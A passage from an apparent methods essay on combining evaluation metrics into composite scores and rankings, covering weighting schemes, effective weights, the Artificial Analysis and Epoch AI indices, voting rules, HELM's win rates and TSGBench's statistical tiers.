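Once somebody has a use for the data, there is usually a reason to favour one metric. A hospital that wants to publish synthetic patient records has a strong reason to care about leakage. A bank that wants extra training rows for a model it will never share has much less reason to. Often the users disagree about the weights, or the evaluator doesn't know who the users are, but neither is evidence that the metrics are equally important. Suppose half the users would give privacy a weight of 0.1 and the other half 0.6, with the other two metrics sharing the rest. On the fixed-anchor scores, the first group would choose A, the second would choose C, and equal weights would select B. B may be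 a sensible compromise, but the case for it then rests on the value of compromise rather than on the metrics being equally important.

Equal weighting also requires deciding what counts as a separate metric. Suppose the evaluator measures distance with features from three neural networks instead of one, and all three give the generators the same normalised scores. Distance now makes up three fifths of the total, even though the generators haven't changed and all five metrics have equal weights. Keeping one distance but running two privacy attacks that give the same scores would similarly increase privacy's share.

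| Equally weighted metrics | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distance, one utility, one attack | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.725 | B |
| Three distances, one utility, one attack | 0.710 | 0.691 | 0.635 | A |
| One distance, one utility, two attacks | 0.538 | 0.764 | 0.784 | C |

Any of the three generators can win under equal weights, depending on how many versions of each metric the evaluator includes. Many distance metrics are available and they take little computation, while attacks take a lot. So a benchmark that includes whatever is easy to run will tend to give privacy a low weight, even if nobody decided that it should.

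A common remedy is to average the metrics within each group and then average the groups, as Ketata and colleagues do with fidelity, utility and privacy. Extra distance metrics then don't increase their group's weight, but the result depends on the choice of groups. If fidelity and utility formed one group and privacy the other, the weight of privacy would rise from a third to a half, and the overall score of the real training data would fall from 57.66 to about 43. The same regrouping makes C the winner among A, B and C.

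### Nominal and effective weight

Equal nominal weights don't give metrics equal influence on the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain this with the example of a university dean who averages each staff member's scores for publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each score a weight of one third.

Suppose first that the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation between a score and the total is then 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but for unrelated scores the three values must add up to 1.) A lecturer's place in the ranking depends mostly on publications because lecturers differ more in publications than in the other two scores.

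The dean could divide each score by its standard deviation, but correlations between the scores can still make their influence on the total unequal. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and neither is correlated with publications. The squared correlations with the total are then 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. Whoever does well at teaching usually does well at administration too, so those two scores tend to raise or lower the total together, and publications have less influence on it.

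The effective weight of a metric is how much it in fact moves the composite or the ranking. Stanley and Wang, who studied educational tests, proposed a formula for it in 1968:

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k s_k,\, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)},$$

where the covariance and variance run over the models in the comparison pool. The effective weights of all the metrics add up to 1. In the dean's second case they are 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39, although the nominal weights are all 0.33.

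For generators A, B and C, equal nominal weights and fixed anchors give effective weights of −0.80 for distance, −0.47 for utility and 2.27 for attack success. Attack success dominates the composite because its scores range from 0.20 to 0.96, much more widely than the others. The effective weights for distance and utility are negative because A is best on both but has the lowest composite.

Because of such negative values, Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure they call the main effect. It is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one variable could stay fixed:

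$$\eta_k^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[S \mid s_k]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}.$$

When the composite rises or falls with the variable in a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation. It also works for curved relationships, which were common in their data. However, squaring removes the sign. In the example with three generators, the straight-line version gives distance a main effect of 0.68, so distance looks important even though a better distance goes with a worse composite. An evaluator whose metrics conflict should also check the correlations' signs.

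Nominal weights and main effects often differ widely in published indices. *Ratings and rankings* examines several cases, including the 2009 Human Development Index, which gave life expectancy a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, although their main effects were 0.80 and 0.81. All four variables in the index were strongly correlated, so each ranked the countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the teacher-student ratio had a weight of 20% but accounted for only about 9% of the summed main effects. Employers' opinions had a weight of 10% and accounted for about 24%.

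Negative correlations can leave a variable with almost no influence on a composite score. In the Sustainable Society Index, "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World" each had a weight of two sevenths. Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the second constant would have removed less than a tenth.

Developers can try to decide how much influence each variable should have and then calculate the weights that would produce it. The dean could make all three scores equally influential by giving publications a weight of 0.46 and the other two 0.27 each. With real data this usually fails. Paruolo and colleagues tried it on five indices, and four of them needed at least one negative weight, so that doing better on that variable would lower the total. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights,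 and these were 0.41 and 0.16 for the two variables that were supposed to be equally important.

With fixed anchors, nominal weights determine how much gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another, so evaluators shouldn't always adjust them until the effective weights look right. If every generator in a pool leaked equally, privacy would rightly have an effective weight of zero, because it would give no reason to choose one generator over another. Raising its nominal weight until small differences in leakage decided the ranking would be a mistake, however much the users cared about privacy.

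Effective weights also depend on which models are in the pool. Adding the weak generator D to the example changes them from −0.80, −0.47 and 2.27 to 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, because D's very poor distance now accounts for most of the variation. But the scores of A, B and C stay the same. A reader can use effective weights to see which metrics separated the models in one comparison, but they are not a good target for setting nominal weights.

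The same caution applies to correlated metrics. The OECD warns that two variables that measure the same thing count it twice, but it also warns against reducing weights just because a correlation is high. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Including both is double counting only if they describe the same aspect of business. Distances computed with two similar image networks clearly measure the same thing twice. Fidelity and utility are harder to judge, because they are often correlated but a user may have separate reasons for wanting each.

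### How one setting changed the agreement between two metrics

The result of a check for double counting may also change with the details of the evaluation. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026)
compares eight methods and baselines for predicting how the activity of a cell's genes changes when an experimenter suppresses one of them, using six datasets and four metrics. Two of the metrics, mean squared error and Pearson correlation with the observed changes, measure how accurate the predicted changes are. The other two, Precision and Overlap, measure how many of the genes that a method lists as most changed are really among the most changed.

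All four metrics need a cut-off $N$, the number of top genes to look at, and published studies have used very different values. Panagopoulos and colleagues varied $N$ from 50 to 4,000 and calculated Kendall's $\tau_b$ for each pair of metrics. $\tau_b$ is 1 when both metrics rank the methods identically and near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. As $N$ rose from 50 to 4,000, $\tau_b$ fell from 0.83 to 0.03 between Precision and Overlap, but only from 0.77 to 0.66 between squared error and correlation.

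Precision and Overlap count hits in the same way and differ only in how much of the lists they cover. The cutoff for Overlap is the number of genes that changed significantly in the experiment, and the cutoff for Precision is the number that the method predicts to change significantly. This second number is badly inflated because many methods predict a single profile for each suppressed gene, and the evaluation software copies this profile once for every observed cell. The significance test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as with one copy, though the copies add no information.

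As a result, 67.1% of the 620.9 million predicted changes passed as significant. Even a baseline that always predicts the average untreated cell reached 69.2%. At $N = 4{,}000$, only 6% of cases had that many genes with real significant changes, while 94% had that many with predicted significant changes, so the number of genes included in Precision kept growing with $N$ long after the number in Overlap had stopped. Raising $N$ from 50 to 4,000 changed the best method according to Precision in 86.7% of the evaluations, compared with at most a third for the other metrics.

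An average of the four metrics would give each a nominal weight of 25% at every cut-off. Precision and Overlap nearly coincide at small cut-offs, so at $N = 50$ the average would come close to counting one metric twice. At $N = 4{,}000$, a quarter of the weight would go to a metric distorted by copied data. Panagopoulos and colleagues warn that such averages are sensitive to $N$, and their own benchmark keeps the metrics separate and uses only cut-offs up to 200. In that benchmark, a random forest that uses known gene functions comes first on three of the four metrics. Two of those three are Precision and Overlap, so the result is weaker evidence than wins on three distinct metrics would be.

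### What equal weights have going for them

The best defence of equal weights, whether or not they are correct, is that they are transparent and leave less room for choosing weights after seeing the results. A researcher who had developed generator A and already knew the scores could give privacy a weight of 0.15, justify this by citing the importance of realism, and report that A had won. This is much harder with weights of one third each. Unequal weights need an explanation, and readers have good reason to be suspicious if those weights favour the researcher's own model.

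The OECD similarly accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but thinks a composite can still be valid if the whole process is transparent.

This is a good defence, though most of the protection comes from fixing the weights in advance. If a benchmark published weights of 50%, 25% and 25% a year before anyone submitted a model, they would be as hard to manipulate as equal weights. Equal weights also give very little protection if the researcher can still choose the metrics, the groups or the anchors afterwards. Adding two redundant distance metrics made A the winner, just as lowering the weight of privacy would have.

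### Which weights favour which generator

Instead of defending a single set of weights, an evaluator can work out which weights would make each model the winner. Let privacy have the weight $w$ and let distance and utility share the rest equally. With the fixed-anchor scores, the composites are

$$\begin{aligned}
S_A &= 0.876\,(1-w) + 0.20\,w,\\
S_B &= 0.729\,(1-w) + 0.80\,w,\\
S_C &= 0.607\,(1-w) + 0.96\,w.
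\end{aligned}$$

Each number in front of $(1-w)$ is the average of that generator's distance and utility scores. Solving $S_A = S_B$ gives $w \approx 0.20$, and solving $S_B = S_C$ gives $w \approx 0.43$. Generator A therefore leads when the privacy weight $w$ is below about 0.20, B leads between the two values, and C leads above about 0.43.

| Weight of privacy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.642 |
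| 0.20 | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.678 |
| 0.33 | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.725 |
| 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

Equal weights fall well inside the range where B wins, so a moderate disagreement about how much privacy should count wouldn't change the winner. But at a privacy weight of 0.20, A and B are almost tied, and the result would depend on a weight that nobody could justify to two decimal places.

These ranges hold only for one set of anchors. If the distance scale ran from 100 to 0 instead of 10 to 0, A would lead only below about 0.09, and C would already lead from about 0.32. A statement such as "privacy counts for 30%" therefore means little without the scale.

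A weight is easier to judge when converted back into the original units. With the original anchors and equal weights, one unit of distance counts as much as 0.05 of attack success. At $w = 0.20$, it counts as much as 0.10, and at $w = 0.43$, about 0.03. A data protection officer may have no opinion about whether privacy deserves 20% or 43%, but can probably say whether they would accept an attack success of 0.70 instead of 0.60 to get data one unit closer to the real data.

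### Asking experts or letting the data decide

The OECD's handbook describes several alternatives to equal weighting. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, often 100, over the variables. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 variables, because experts find it hard to keep more in mind. Experts also usually distribute the points by importance, but in an arithmetic or geometric mean the weights work as trade-offs. They determine how large a gain in one variable makes up for a loss in another, which the experts were not asked to judge.

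Weights can also be set statistically, without expert judgment. An evaluator can take them from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that capture most of the variation among the models. This method favors variables that vary together, regardless of how important anyone considers them, and it doesn't work if the variables are uncorrelated. Paruolo and colleagues note that the resulting weights are hard to interpret and explain, and that few index developers use them.

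The "benefit of the doubt" approach gives each country, or each model, the weights that suit it best, and scores it relative to the best competitor under those weights. Generators A, B and C would all get the top score, because each comes first for some value of $w$. This is a fair way to identify models that don't come first under any weights, such as D, but it provides no basis for choosing among the other three.

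### Weights set by judgement: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known composites for language models take two very different approaches. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. Its staff choose the index's components and their weights. Version 5.0.1, current at the start of December, groups nine evaluations into four categories, each weighted 25%.

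| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks or questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
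| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

The categories have equal weight, but the evaluations don't, and the weights of individual questions differ even more. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, has the same weight as HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions. CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Repeating an evaluation makes its result less noisy but doesn't change its weight. In the version 5 results, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point, 58 to 57. A model would gain one point by solving four more CritPt problems in every repeat.

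The index is a weighted arithmetic mean, so high scores on some evaluations can fully offset low scores on others, but several evaluations have much stricter internal scoring rules. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, an AI agent in AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, gets no credit for a task if it breaks any of the task's rules, even if it completes every objective. In FrontierCode, a code change that fails any essential check also scores zero. AA-Omniscience has separate weights for correct answers (10%) and for not making up false ones (5%), which a single accuracy figure would mix.

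AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because it doesn't produce a percentage. It gives agents long office projects, and AI judges grade the results and compare them in pairs. Artificial Analysis then summarises everything as an Elo rating, a scale originally for chess players on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one would beat the other. The rating enters the index as

$$s = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)\right).$$

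A rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2,500 or more scores 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000 by definition, which gives it 0.25. Every additional 100 rating points add 0.05 to the score. Since the score has a weight of 15%, this adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index.

The figure of 2,000 therefore works as a second, less visible weight. If the scale were 1,000 rating points wide, the same gap of 100 would add 1.5 points, and the published weight would still be 15%. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later competitors can't change the rating, but it may revise the reference values as models improve.

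Nominal weights also change quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, a weight of 20% in version 4.1, the largest of any test. Its weight had fallen to 10% by version 4.3 in September, and version 5 did not include it. Artificial Analysis gives sensible reasons for many of its changes. For example, it dropped an instruction-following test in June and a science test, GPQA Diamond, in September because leading models had become too good for either test to separate them. Such a test has little effective weight, whatever its nominal weight. If the leading models all scored between 93% and 95%, a test with a weight of 6% would add at most 0.12 points to the difference between any two of their composite scores.

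The other main reason to give some tests more weight is to limit cheating. In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests whose tasks or answers are private, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The share of such tests rose to 60% in version 5. The OECD handbook discusses the similar idea of giving more weight to the most reliable data, but warns that this favours whatever is easiest to measure well.

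Reasonable decisions of this sort still help some models and hurt others. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, a scientific coding test, and Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Version 5 dropped SciCode and kept the other three. Moving a weight of 5% from a test where one model leads by 20 points to a test where the two are level shifts the gap between them by one point, which matters when models are this close.

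### Weights implied by a fitted model: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI doesn't choose weights for its Capabilities Index at all. It assumes that each language model has a single underlying capability and estimates it from the model's benchmark results. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

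$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases beyond that point.

WeirdML, which tests unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

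| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty very well but gives little information about models far above or below it. WeirdML is less sensitive but useful over a wider range.

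Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Since only differences between capabilities affect the predictions, the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. For every other model, it reports an average and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true capability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are set by definition, even though their capabilities aren't known perfectly. The other models' intervals describe where they stand relative to these two.

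Models don't all have to take the same tests, which is a great advantage over a weighted average. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and a model needs only four scores to enter the fit. Epoch AI first rescales benchmarks on which guessing earns points, so that pure guessing gives 0. It also corrects for known errors in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a perfect model could have scored only 57%, which Epoch AI rescales to 100%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of effort, Epoch AI uses the highest.

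There are no nominal weights in this method, but the formulas imply effective ones. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter around their expected value $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\sigma_b$ measures how noisy the benchmark is. One more point of capability raises the expected score by about $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$. Squaring this sensitivity and dividing it by the variance of the noise gives a standard measure of how much one score reveals about capability, if the properties of the benchmark are already known:

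$$\frac{\big[\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)\big]^2}{4\sigma_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near 145, because a benchmark's weight depends on the square of its slope. The expression $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest at a score of 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as large, so a benchmark automatically loses influence as models master it, whereas Artificial Analysis has to make that adjustment by hand.

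But a benchmark also gets a steep slope and little noise when its scores agree with those of the other benchmarks. The implied weights therefore depend on how well a benchmark tracks what the collection has in common, not on how much anyone values the skill it tests. They also depend on which benchmarks are included. FrontierMath alone supplies 4 of the 59, two versions for each of two difficulty levels, although Epoch AI uses only the newer version if a model has been tested on both.

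### Is there only one capability?

This approach makes sense if benchmarks mostly measure one thing. Epoch AI supports that assumption by reporting a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, this gap should be much larger.

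However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, for reasons Epoch AI acknowledges. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models. More importantly, the models span several years, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. That produces a high correlation even if the two tests would rank the models people are choosing between today completely differently. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI calculates the index from those benchmarks.

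In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. They chose a single scale because it was the simplest version to try. The scale predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this pattern of errors as weak evidence that the developers were optimising for different things.

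The problem is more obvious when the comparison includes people, because no single capability score can rank people and models correctly on both ARC-AGI's puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people find the puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on the science questions, while many language models struggle with the puzzles and do better on the science questions.

The assumption fails for generators of synthetic data even when the comparison includes no people. Distance and utility rank the generators A, B and C in the same order, and attack success ranks them in reverse. Epoch AI's statistical model allows only positive slopes, so it can't represent a metric that gets worse as the shared capability rises. Because the other two metrics agree, the model would probably treat attack success as an almost flat, very noisy benchmark and give it hardly any weight. A would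 then rank first regardless of how much of its training data it leaked.

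## Ranks and win rates: what they avoid and what they lose

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose scales and anchors can discard the values and keep only the order of the models on each metric. For generators A, B and C, this leaves three rankings to combine into one. Voting theorists have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of metrics and candidates in place of models. Benchmark researchers have borrowed many of their rules.

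### Four ways to combine rankings

A model's mean rank is the average of its positions on the individual metrics. A comes first on two metrics and third on the other, so its mean rank is 1.67. B has 2.00 and C has 2.33, so A wins.

In a Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, a model gets one point on each metric for every model it beats. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. The mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on each metric, averaged over the metrics. It is 0.67 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.33 for C.

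These three rules always agree if there are no ties. In a pool of $M$ models, a model in position $r$ beats $M - r$ others. With $K$ metrics and a mean rank of $\bar r_m$ for model $m$,

$$\text{Borda}_m = K\,(M - \bar r_m), \qquad \text{win rate}_m = \frac{M - \bar r_m}{M - 1}.$$

Both numbers go up when the mean rank goes down, so all three produce the same order. Ties can change this because people count them differently. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, define the win rate so that a tie counts as a loss for both models, whereas *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* counts it as a win for both. The three rules agree if a tie counts as half a win and each tied model gets the average of the tied positions.

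Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the model that is better on more metrics wins. A beats both B and C on distance and utility, and B beats C on the same two metrics. The order is again A, B, C.

### Testing the case for ranks

Ranks need no common scale. Moving the worst anchor for distance from 10 to 100 changed the winner under the arithmetic mean from B to C, but the choice of anchor cannot affect a ranking by distance. Taking logarithms or reciprocals doesn't change a ranking either, provided the evaluator keeps track of which direction is better. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, base their argument for voting rules on this. An evaluator who can tell which of two models is better on accuracy and which is better on computing cost can rank them on each, without the rate of exchange needed to add the two metrics together.

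Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values. In the Atari comparison, the score of 50 on James Bond would count as just one first place out of 55.

Ranks and win rates discard the size of the gaps between generators. Generator A comes last on attack success whether the attack succeeds 61% of the time or always, so an increase of 0.39 would leave its mean rank at 1.67. But if A's attack success fell by only 0.02, from 0.61 to 0.59, it would drop below B's 0.60. A's mean rank would then improve to 1.33, and B's would worsen to 2.33.

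This makes ranks sensitive to noise when models are close together. *TSGBench*, the benchmark of time-series generators, includes a discriminative score, which measures how easily a classifier can tell generated series from real ones and runs from 0 (best) to 0.5 (worst). Ang and colleagues found that almost every method scored around 0.5 on the Energy and Energy Long datasets. An average of scores would treat those methods as equally bad, but a ranking spreads them from first to tenth unless their scores are exactly equal.

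The score is noisy at the other end too. When Ang and colleagues compared a set of long series with an exact copy of itself, the discriminative score was 0.010 (standard deviation 0.007). A fresh sample from the same source scored 0.003 (standard deviation 0.005), so it would rank above the exact copy by chance.

Ranks don't remove the need to choose weights either, because a mean rank weights every metric equally. Suppose the evaluator runs two privacy attacks that rank the generators identically. A, B and C then tie with a mean rank of 2.00. With a third such attack, C comes first with 1.80, followed by B with 2.00 and A with 2.20.

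Ranks still allow a model to compensate for a bad result on one metric with good results on others. A's two first places make up for its last place on privacy, just as its high scores did under the arithmetic mean. One position on utility now always offsets one position on attack success, however large or small the underlying differences in score. Nobody would choose this trade-off deliberately, because the rate of exchange between the scores themselves depends on how close together the competitors happen to be.

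### Weak competitors can still change the winner

Suppose we add the weak generator D again, then a similar generator E with a distance of 22, a utility of 0.68 and an attack success of 0.72. B and C beat both on every metric.

| Generator | Mean rank, pool of A, B and C | After D joins | After D and E join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
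| D | – | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| E | – | – | 4.67 |

A drops from first place to a tie with C for second, although A, B and C perform exactly as before. D and E both rank between B and A on attack success, so each pushes A down one position on that metric. On distance and utility, D and E rank last, so they don't change the other models' positions.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property from voting theory under which whether A ranks above B should depend only on how the metrics compare A with B. Min-max scaling also violated it when D widened the ranges.

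Head-to-head results make it easier to see what went wrong. The table gives the share of the three metrics on which each generator beats each of the others.

| Generator | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Against E | Mean win rate, A to C | Mean win rate, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.33 | – | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
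| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A model's mean win rate is the average share of metrics on which it beats each other model. A wins two of three metrics against every other model, so its average stays at two thirds whichever models are included. B loses to A but beats D and E on all three metrics, which raises its average enough to put it first. Pairwise majority depends only on whether each share is above one half, so A still beats every other model and stays first.

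The new order does reflect the wide gap between A and B on attack success, which the three-way ranking couldn't show, but only because D and E happen to fall between them. If D and E had leaked slightly more than A, with attack successes of 0.95 and 0.96, A would have kept its mean rank of 1.67 and its lead, even though the gap between A and B would have been just as wide.

To measure how often such reversals happen, Rofin and colleagues started a leaderboard with two randomly chosen systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the existing order. They repeated this 50 times with results from GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems).

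| Rule | How it works | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Averages the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | Pairwise majority wins minus losses | 2.76 | 0.90 |
| Plurality | Counts first places only | 5.26 | 1.98 |
| Borda | One point per system beaten | 7.96 | 5.38 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on | 9.10 | 4.24 |

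The Copeland rule is steadier than Borda, but adding a system can still change its ranking, because the new system can give one model a win and another a loss. Plurality's lower count of changes overstates its stability, because systems that stay tied can't change places. It left 25 systems tied on GLUE, since most systems never come first on any task.

### What happened in HELM

HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) was the best-known language-model benchmark to rank models by mean win rate. Its tests produced different kinds of scores, such as the share of exactly correct answers and a measure of translation quality. For *HELM Lite*, a smaller version released about a year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues considered averaging these scores but thought that doing so was "dubious semantically". They chose the mean win rate instead, but acknowledged that readers can't interpret it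 without knowing which models are in the comparison.

Perlitz and colleagues had by then found that this drawback affected the top of HELM's ranking. They analysed the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, each a group of one or more datasets. The two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was in the pool.

Perlitz and colleagues argue that such reversals should be expected, because developers usually release a model in several sizes. The small versions have much the same strengths as the large one but are slightly worse at everything, so the large version beats them on every test, while a competitor with different strengths beats them only on some. Generators D and E would help B in this way if they were smaller versions of it. A developer could exploit the effect by submitting many copies of its model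 after spoiling one answer per test in each copy.

The mean win rate can also unfairly favor a model with missing results. If a model has no result on a scenario, HELM leaves that scenario out of the model's average. Perlitz and colleagues give the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which average 0.6. This model loses to one with 0.8 on all three scenarios. If its third result were missing, the first model would average 0.9 and win. With plain averages, GReaT similarly benefited from having no result on the News dataset.

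The grouping of datasets was another weakness. HELM averaged a model's scores within each scenario before comparing models, to stop a skill with many datasets from counting too much. But Perlitz and colleagues found that datasets in the same scenario ranked models no more similarly than datasets from different scenarios, so the grouping prevented little double counting. It also made the ranking less stable. In their simulations of equally reasonable choices of tests, the leading pairs of models swapped places 22% of the time with the grouping and 14% without it.

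Adjacent models in HELM's ranking also swapped places often when Perlitz and colleagues redrew the test questions at random, even with the full number of questions. Models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time on average with only a quarter of the questions. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that HELM could sort models into small groups but that discussing its top model was "pointless".

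According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the 2025 leaderboard HELM Capabilities replaced the mean win rate with the mean score, because a model's win rate depended on which other models were in the pool and reacted strongly to small differences in scores. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) also reports mean scores, over seven Arabic benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks consist of questions with a correct answer, so averaging their scores raises fewer problems of scale than averaging exam results with translation quality. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since 1 June 2026, volunteers maintain the software, but no new evaluations will appear on the leaderboards.

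HELM could have kept win rates and used a fixed set of opponents instead. If every model's win rate came from the same reference set of older models, later entrants couldn't change it. Somebody would have to choose that set, much as they would choose anchors for a composite score. The reference models would also have to stay close in strength to the new ones. For instance, B and C both beat D and E on every metric, so a reference set of D and E would give B and C the same win rate.

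### TSGBench and tests on mean ranks

In *TSGBench*, Ang and colleagues ranked ten methods for generating time series, using ten datasets and twelve evaluation measures. Two of the measures are plots for visual inspection, so the ranking uses the other ten. Three of these rely on trained models, four compare statistical features of real and generated series, two measure distances between series, and one is training time. Lower is better on all ten.

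No method ranks first on every measure and every dataset. The dataset rankings use each method's average rank over the measures. TimeVAE and LS4 do well on the distance measures and train quickly, while COSCI-GAN and RTSGAN lead on the measures that use trained models. These four methods and TimeVQVAE tend to rank near the top both by measure and by dataset.

To find out which differences could be due to chance, Ang and colleagues used a Friedman test followed by Conover's test. The Friedman test starts from the assumption that all methods are equally good, so that each of $N$ rankings is a random shuffle and the mean ranks should lie close together. It measures how far apart they are with

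$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{M(M+1)}\left[\sum_{m}\bar r_m^{\,2} - \frac{M(M+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

For generators A, B and C, with three rankings and mean ranks of 1.67, 2.00 and 2.33, the statistic is 0.67. It would be 0 if the mean ranks were equal and 6 if all three rankings were identical. Randomly shuffling the rankings gives a value of at least 0.67 about 94% of the time, so A's lead is no evidence that the generators differ in general. Three rankings are too few to show much in any case, since even identical rankings would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

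A significant Friedman test indicates only that some methods differ. Conover's test then compares them in pairs, and two methods count as different if the gap between their average ranks exceeds a threshold calculated from the ranks of all the methods. *TSGBench* uses this test to sort its ten methods into four tiers.

| Tier | Methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | TimeVQVAE, TimeVAE, COSCI-GAN, LS4, RTSGAN |
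| 2 | Fourier Flow, AEC-GAN, TimeGAN |
| 3 | GT-GAN |
| 4 | RGAN |

The tiers are more useful than a ranking from 1 to 10. TimeVQVAE and TimeVAE lead noticeably in average rank, but the test doesn't separate them from the other three models in their tier. A user could reasonably choose among the five by training time or by the measure that matters most for the task.

The boundaries between the tiers are less certain than the test suggests, because it assumes that the rankings are independent of one another. Some are near-duplicates, and their agreement makes differences between methods look better established than they are. Ang and colleagues observe that the four feature-based measures rank the methods consistently within each dataset, so including all four is almost like counting one ranking four times. Energy and Stock also each appear twice among the ten datasets, in a short and a long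 version.

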